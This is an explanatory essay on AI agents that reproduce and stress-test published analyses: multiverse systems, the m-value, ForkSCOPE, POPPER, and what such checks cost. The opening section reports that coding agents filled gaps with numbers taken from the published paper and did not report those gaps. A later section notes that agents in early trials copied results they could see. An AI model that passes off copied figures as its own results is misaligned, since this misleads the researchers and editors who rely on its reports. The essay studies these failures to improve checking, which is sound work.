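| What the agent received | Claude Code, correct attempts | Codex, correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The code and whatever data existed | 30 | 30 |
| The same, plus the published paper | 19 | 27 |
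| The same, plus an instruction to match the paper | 21 | 18 |

The instruction told agents to explore alternative defensible approaches and select the results closest to the published ones. Alizadeh and colleagues blame it for the drop in both agents, but Claude Code had already fallen to 19 when it was only given the paper. Only Codex clearly got worse because of the instruction, and the test had only ten tasks. In both cases the agents took numbers from the paper to fill gaps they should have reported. Editors can prevent this by withholding the paper until the agent has produced its own numbers. The problem matters more in medicine, where outsiders often can't get the data.

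### Rebuilding an analysis from its description

Rerunning a script repeats any mistake in it, but an agent that writes its own code from the methods section could expose the mistake. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tested this on 48 economics and political science papers whose results people had already reproduced. A language model extracted the methods from each paper and blanked out the numbers in its tables, because agents in early trials had often copied results they could see. An agent then received the methods, the data and the empty tables, and wrote code to fill in the numbers.

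The researchers tried seven combinations of model and software. Depending on the combination, 78% to 91% of the rebuilt regression coefficients had the same sign as the originals, while guessing "positive" every time would have been right 68% of the time. The best agent's estimates fell within the original 95% confidence interval more than 80% of the time. The average cost per paper ranged from $0.93 to $7.54, and the most expensive system was the most accurate.

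Since people had already reproduced these papers, a mismatch usually doesn't mean the published number was wrong. Even the best agent got the wrong sign on 9% of the coefficients it produced, or about eight per paper. An editor who counted every mismatch against the paper would wrongly flag many sound ones.

Vague papers caused more of the mismatches than anything else. One omitted the code that stood for Democrats in the data, and an agent guessed 100 instead of 200. The Boston team found the same weakness in health research when it rebuilt 150 database studies. So when an agent fails to rebuild a study, the paper's vagueness is often to blame. But agents are also inconsistent. When Kohler and colleagues ran the same agent again, about half of the coefficients differed from the earlier run by more than would be expected by chance.

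Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave the agent more freedom in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*. Claude Opus 4.7 received one claim from each of 180 studies, with the paper and the data, and made its own choices where the paper was unclear. It reached the original conclusion in 80% of the 169 studies for which it produced a usable estimate, but came close to the original effect size in only 24%. Asking the agent to support or criticise the claim changed the 24% figure by only four percentage points.

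The researchers compared the AI with people on 82 of these studies. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes the human project, in which at least five researchers independently reanalysed a claim from each of 100 studies. It took 507 analysts several years. The human reanalyses agreed with the original conclusion in 83% of the 82 studies, and the AI agreed in 95%.

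More agreement with the original conclusions isn't necessarily better. The AI's effect sizes were moderately correlated with the original ones (0.46) but hardly at all with those of the human reanalysts (0.11). Holtdirk and colleagues caution that the model may have followed the paper more closely. If more than one in twenty of these conclusions depended on a lucky choice of specification, a checker that agreed with 95% of them must have missed some.

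### Running the analyses the authors didn't report

A result can be reproducible even if only one of 504 specifications produced it. A multiverse analysis, which runs many reasonable specifications and compares the results, would expose this, but it used to take more work than most teams could manage. After their experiment with 150 agents on market data, Gao and Xiao built a system that runs multiverse analyses of published papers. It gives each job to a separate agent so that no agent checks its own work.

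The system first tries to reproduce the paper's main estimate and stops if it can't. A listing agent then reads the paper, the data and the code, and writes down every choice the authors could have made differently. Each option must correspond to a variable or file that exists. In the invented study of a blood marker and depression, the list would include the survey years, the cut-offs for the marker, the definition of depression and the variables to adjust for.

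A validation agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. An option must make theoretical sense, be statistically sound and not duplicate another. The same agent decides how to test for significance. It does both before the alternative estimates exist, so it can't favor options for their results. In the marker study, it should reject every specification that ignores income.

An implementation agent then writes one script to run what remains. There are far too many combinations of options to run them all, so the system varies the four to eight choices that matter most and fixes the rest at sensible defaults. Finally, a review agent compares the script with the approved list and the raw data, and can block the results until someone fixes the errors. Across ten papers, it found five errors serious enough to make the results worthless and about 40 other major ones. In one case,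 the real effect had leaked into an agent's placebo test, which looks for an effect where none should exist, and the output would still have looked plausible.

Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten papers from a leading management journal. The listing agent found 1,857 options, the validation agent rejected 281, and the final scripts produced 1,755 estimates. The survival rate is the share of specifications in which the estimate has the same direction as the published one and is significant under the chosen test.

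| Paper | Same direction | Survival rate | What the system found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | The effect is real in every version but about half the published size |
| B | 72% | 9% | The significance test was too lenient, but a second method in the paper held up |
| C | 95% | 3% | The significance test was too lenient |
| D, first outcome | 99% | 78% | The result held |
| D, second outcome | 40% | 7% | The result depended on a selected group |
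| E | 22% | 0% | The comparison group included units that had already been treated |
| F, main result | 100% | 67% | The result held |
| F, supporting result | 68% | 20% | The evidence was weaker |
| G | 95% | 17% | Significance depended on how the data were cleaned |
| H | 77% | 0% | No version passed a test based on the study's random assignment |
| I | 64% | 10% | The groups were already diverging before the treatment |
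| J | 93% | 47% | An "effect" appeared before its supposed cause |

The effect usually kept its direction but often lost statistical significance. Paper C shows why. The treatment applied to whole areas, but the paper's test counted smaller units within each area as separate evidence. When the agents treated each area as one unit, the p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.15, although the estimate barely changed. A low survival rate can therefore mean that the data are too thin to settle the question, rather than that the finding is false.

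Five of the ten papers made claims about robustness that their own data contradicted. One stated that a stricter significance test did not change the results, but every headline specification lost significance under it. Another stated that the results were similar without a certain group of treated units, but the estimate fell to about zero when the agents removed them. But when authors had identified an important choice and argued for it, the assessment often supported them. The papers didn't discuss most of the decisive choices.

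The ten assessments cost $28 to $96 each, or $553 in total, and took a median of 3.2 hours of agent time. They can't show how often published findings are fragile, because they cover only ten papers and only half of those were drawn at random. The papers are also anonymous, so outsiders can't check the verdicts.

The verdicts also depend on the model. GPT-5.6, a second company's model, repeated the whole process and reached the same overall verdict on six papers. For Paper H, it used a different significance test and found 38% survival instead of zero. For Paper I, it did not adjust for the earlier divergence between the groups and found 46% instead of 10%. In every case Gao and Xiao observed, leaving an option off the list made the paper look better, so they recommend combining the lists of several models.

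### The m-value

Miao, Pritchard and Zou, whose agents reached opposite answers when given opposite opinions, propose a different measure, the m-value, which shows how unusual a reported result is among all the acceptable analyses of the same data. To calculate it, researchers find the share of analyses with a result at least as high as the reported one and the share with a result at least as low, then double the smaller share, as in a two-sided p-value.

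Suppose the published result for the blood marker in adults over 60 has a z-score of 2.2, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. Agents then run 1,000 acceptable analyses of the marker and depression, and 12 of them have a z-score of 2.2 or more. The m-value is 2 × 12/1,000, or 0.024, so the published result is extreme compared with the other results the data can yield. For a second marker with the same published z-score, 300 of the 1,000 analyses reach 2.2, so the m-value is 0.6 and the published result is typical. The p-value is the same for both markers because it is calculated for one fixed analysis and accounts only for chance in who was sampled.

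For the immigration question, Miao's team compared 897 analyses by human teams with the 4,392 models that had passed AI review, which came from agents with favourable, hostile and neutral opinions. If the human analyses were typical of these models, about 5% would fall in the most extreme 5% of the set, but 13.5% did, and 1.8% fell in the most extreme 1%. Among significant results, 40% of the human teams' fell in the most extreme 5%, compared with 17% of the agents'.

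Miao's team considers this consistent with substantial selective reporting, but the organisers of the human study had removed much of the incentive to report selectively, and there are other explanations. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried, and more varied methods would put more human results at the extremes even without selection. The 897 analyses also came from only 42 teams, so a few teams with unusual methods could account for much of the excess.

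### Choices nobody listed

Both methods depend on the agents thinking of the right choices. *ForkSCOPE* starts from finished analyses instead. It reads their code and written reports, extracts each decision, and groups decisions about the same question, without a predefined list.

Its developers applied it to 204 of the AI analyses of red cards in football from *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, and to 19 analyses by human teams. It found 317 separate analytic choices. Of these, 17 came up in at least a quarter of the analyses, which decided them differently. Many of the most common choices were missing from the original researchers' list, and 60% had no counterpart there. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the report, so a reviewer who read only the report would have missed them.

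ForkSCOPE shows users which choices account for most of the variation in the results, but hides the direction in which each option pushes the answer, which makes it harder to choose options to get a desired result. Its map of choices cost $804 to build and covers one dataset. The map isn't fully stable, since repeated runs on the same input found between about 281 and 317 choices, though they agreed on the common ones. The estimate of unreported decisions roughly doubled when a different model read the code.

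### What does it mean if 80% of analyses agree?

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who has worked on multiverse methods, thinks people will misread these numbers. In *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, Hullman (2026) notes that the most frequent answer in a multiverse isn't necessarily the one most likely to be correct. In a second essay, *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, she describes asking Claude Code to run a multiverse on one of her own studies. It summarised the results by counting how many were significant, which theorists warn against. The specifications aren't a random sample, and some describe the process that generated the data better than others.

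Adding specifications to the marker study can lower its survival rate even though nothing about the marker or depression has changed. Suppose 100 specifications ignore income and are all significant, and 100 adjust for it and are all nonsignificant. The survival rate is 50%. If the listing agent adds a second way of measuring income, it produces another 100 nonsignificant results and the rate falls to 33%.

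*What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman) adds that researchers can disagree about what belongs in a multiverse as easily as they disagree about a single analysis. Two groups ran multiverses on the same surveys of teenagers. One concluded that digital technology had little association with wellbeing, and the other found a substantial harmful association between social media and girls' wellbeing. The specifications in a multiverse may also address different questions. When critics of one large multiverse specified clearly what they wanted to estimate, many of the models that had produced much of the variation no longer made sense.

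The analyses in a multiverse can also all give the same wrong answer. For example, every defensible analysis of the insurance claims in the SAVOR-TIMI case would probably have shown the same false benefit. Paper J comes close to a real example. Of its 192 specifications, 91 supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those also found an effect before the event that was supposed to cause it.

Gao and Xiao accept much of this. They treat the survival rate as a description, not a statistical test, and they screen options for validity so that bad specifications don't count. They also report how much each choice matters by itself. In Paper A, the conclusion survived in 58% of specifications with the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those with an alternative definition. Readers can see from that comparison that the outcome definition is the choice to debate, and the comparison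 doesn't depend much on how many other options are included. The screening step requires judging whether options are defensible and equivalent, and *Multicurious* (Short and colleagues, 2026) offers guidance on how to do that. The m-value can be defended more narrowly, as a clear comparison with what a stated set of agents produced, but it doesn't give the probability that a finding is true.

Using a validation agent to screen analysis options moves the dispute to that agent's judgments, and different models often disagree about which options are valid. Rohrer and colleagues still value the multiverse as a tool for criticism, which seems the right use for it with health databases. Readers have good reason to doubt a result that vanishes when a defensible choice changes, but a result that survives every version could still be wrong, because the same confounding may be present in all of them.

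### Trying to break a claim first

Fa and Culjak propose that when an agent helps to produce a claim from existing data, the claim should come with the best attempt to refute it. The agent that wrote the analysis would also have to propose other explanations and run the checks most likely to overturn the conclusion if it resulted from confounding, selection, bad measurement or an arbitrary choice in the analysis. Journals would require a working package of data and code, and reviewers would use their own agents to challenge the main claim.

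POPPER, a system published by Kexin Huang and colleagues in 2025, shows that part of this is feasible. It designs a series of tests that a true hypothesis should pass and converts each result into an e-value, a measure of evidence that can be multiplied from one test to the next. If the hypothesis is false, an e-value averages at most 1, so the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. E-values of 4, 0.5 and 15 multiply to 30, which would count as support. According to Fa and Culjak, POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as doctoral-level bioinformaticians in much less time. But it works only on existing databases, and a significant association in biased data can still lead it to support a false hypothesis. Fa and Culjak therefore want agents to design new experiments too, and would treat any claim without one as a hypothesis.

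An agent told to disprove a claim has its own bias, as Fa and Culjak's test on NHANES shows. The agent told to find a link between vitamin D and depression reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 additional units of vitamin D in the blood, with a confidence interval from −0.068 to −0.023. The agent told to find no link reported an estimate close to zero. On the same scale, its interval ran from −0.05 to 0.06, which includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was less precise but didn't contradict the first.

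Using fewer people or a cruder measure can make a real effect nonsignificant. A fair attempt at refutation would therefore need more than a nonsignificant result, such as a precise estimate near zero or evidence that the same method finds "effects" in negative controls.

### Will checking keep up?

Checking a result still costs much more than producing one. Gao and Xiao's assessments cost a median of $56 per paper, about 33 times as much as an agent's complete search in Miao's experiment. The m-value costs less per claim when many claims address the same question, because the roughly $100 needed to map a question covers every claim about it. That came to 11 cents for each of the 897 human analyses. But the formulaic NHANES papers hardly ever share a question, so most would need their own map.

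The total cost would still be modest. Assessing all 341 NHANES papers that Suchak's team collected would cost about $19,000, at $56 each. Assessing the roughly 12,000 manuscripts on public data that Frontiers rejected in 2025 would have cost about $670,000. A large publisher could probably afford that, but rejecting the manuscripts without assessing them costs almost nothing. Someone also has to read each assessment and decide which disputed options are reasonable, and cheaper agents don't reduce that work.

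Gao and Xiao suggest starting with voluntary assessments that authors run before submission. Since careful authors would use them but paper mills wouldn't, editors could commission assessments instead. However, Gao and Xiao point out that nobody knows how often the system raises false alarms, and that authors would need a chance to contest its findings. Editors also can't simply send unpublished manuscripts and data to a commercial AI service.

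Access to data is the larger obstacle in medicine. Anyone can recheck a paper that uses NHANES or CDC WONDER, but outsiders can't recheck most papers that use TriNetX. Hospitals and insurers could run a checking agent's code on their own computers, as researchers did with GPT-5.2's code for the confidential market data, but they would have to pay for the computers and staff.

The systems have also had little testing on health records. Kohler's team used economics and political science papers, and Gao and Xiao used business research. Miao's team calculated m-values for the immigration data but not for its NHANES question. Studies of health records also require deciding who counts as a patient, and even expert teams have disagreed widely on this. An AI checker would probably rebuild fewer of these studies correctly and raise more false alarms.

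If journals adopt automated checks, Hullman expects acceptance rates to fall at first, then recover as authors run the same checks throughout a project. Some of the recovery would come from better papers, since an author who finds a coding mistake before submission will usually fix it. But an AI analyst could also search every pair of NHANES variables for associations that pass. Fragile results would drop out of the literature, while associations with strong, stable confounding would remain alongside real effects, and passing the checks would make the confounded findings more convincing.

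Authors could also weaken the check by limiting what they share. Gao and Xiao's listing agent can propose only options that the shared files allow, so if an author left income out of the files, the agent could not propose adjusting for it. Checkers can get round this when the original data are public. For one paper, Gao and Xiao rebuilt the outcome from public records so that they could test choices that the paper's processed file had ruled out.
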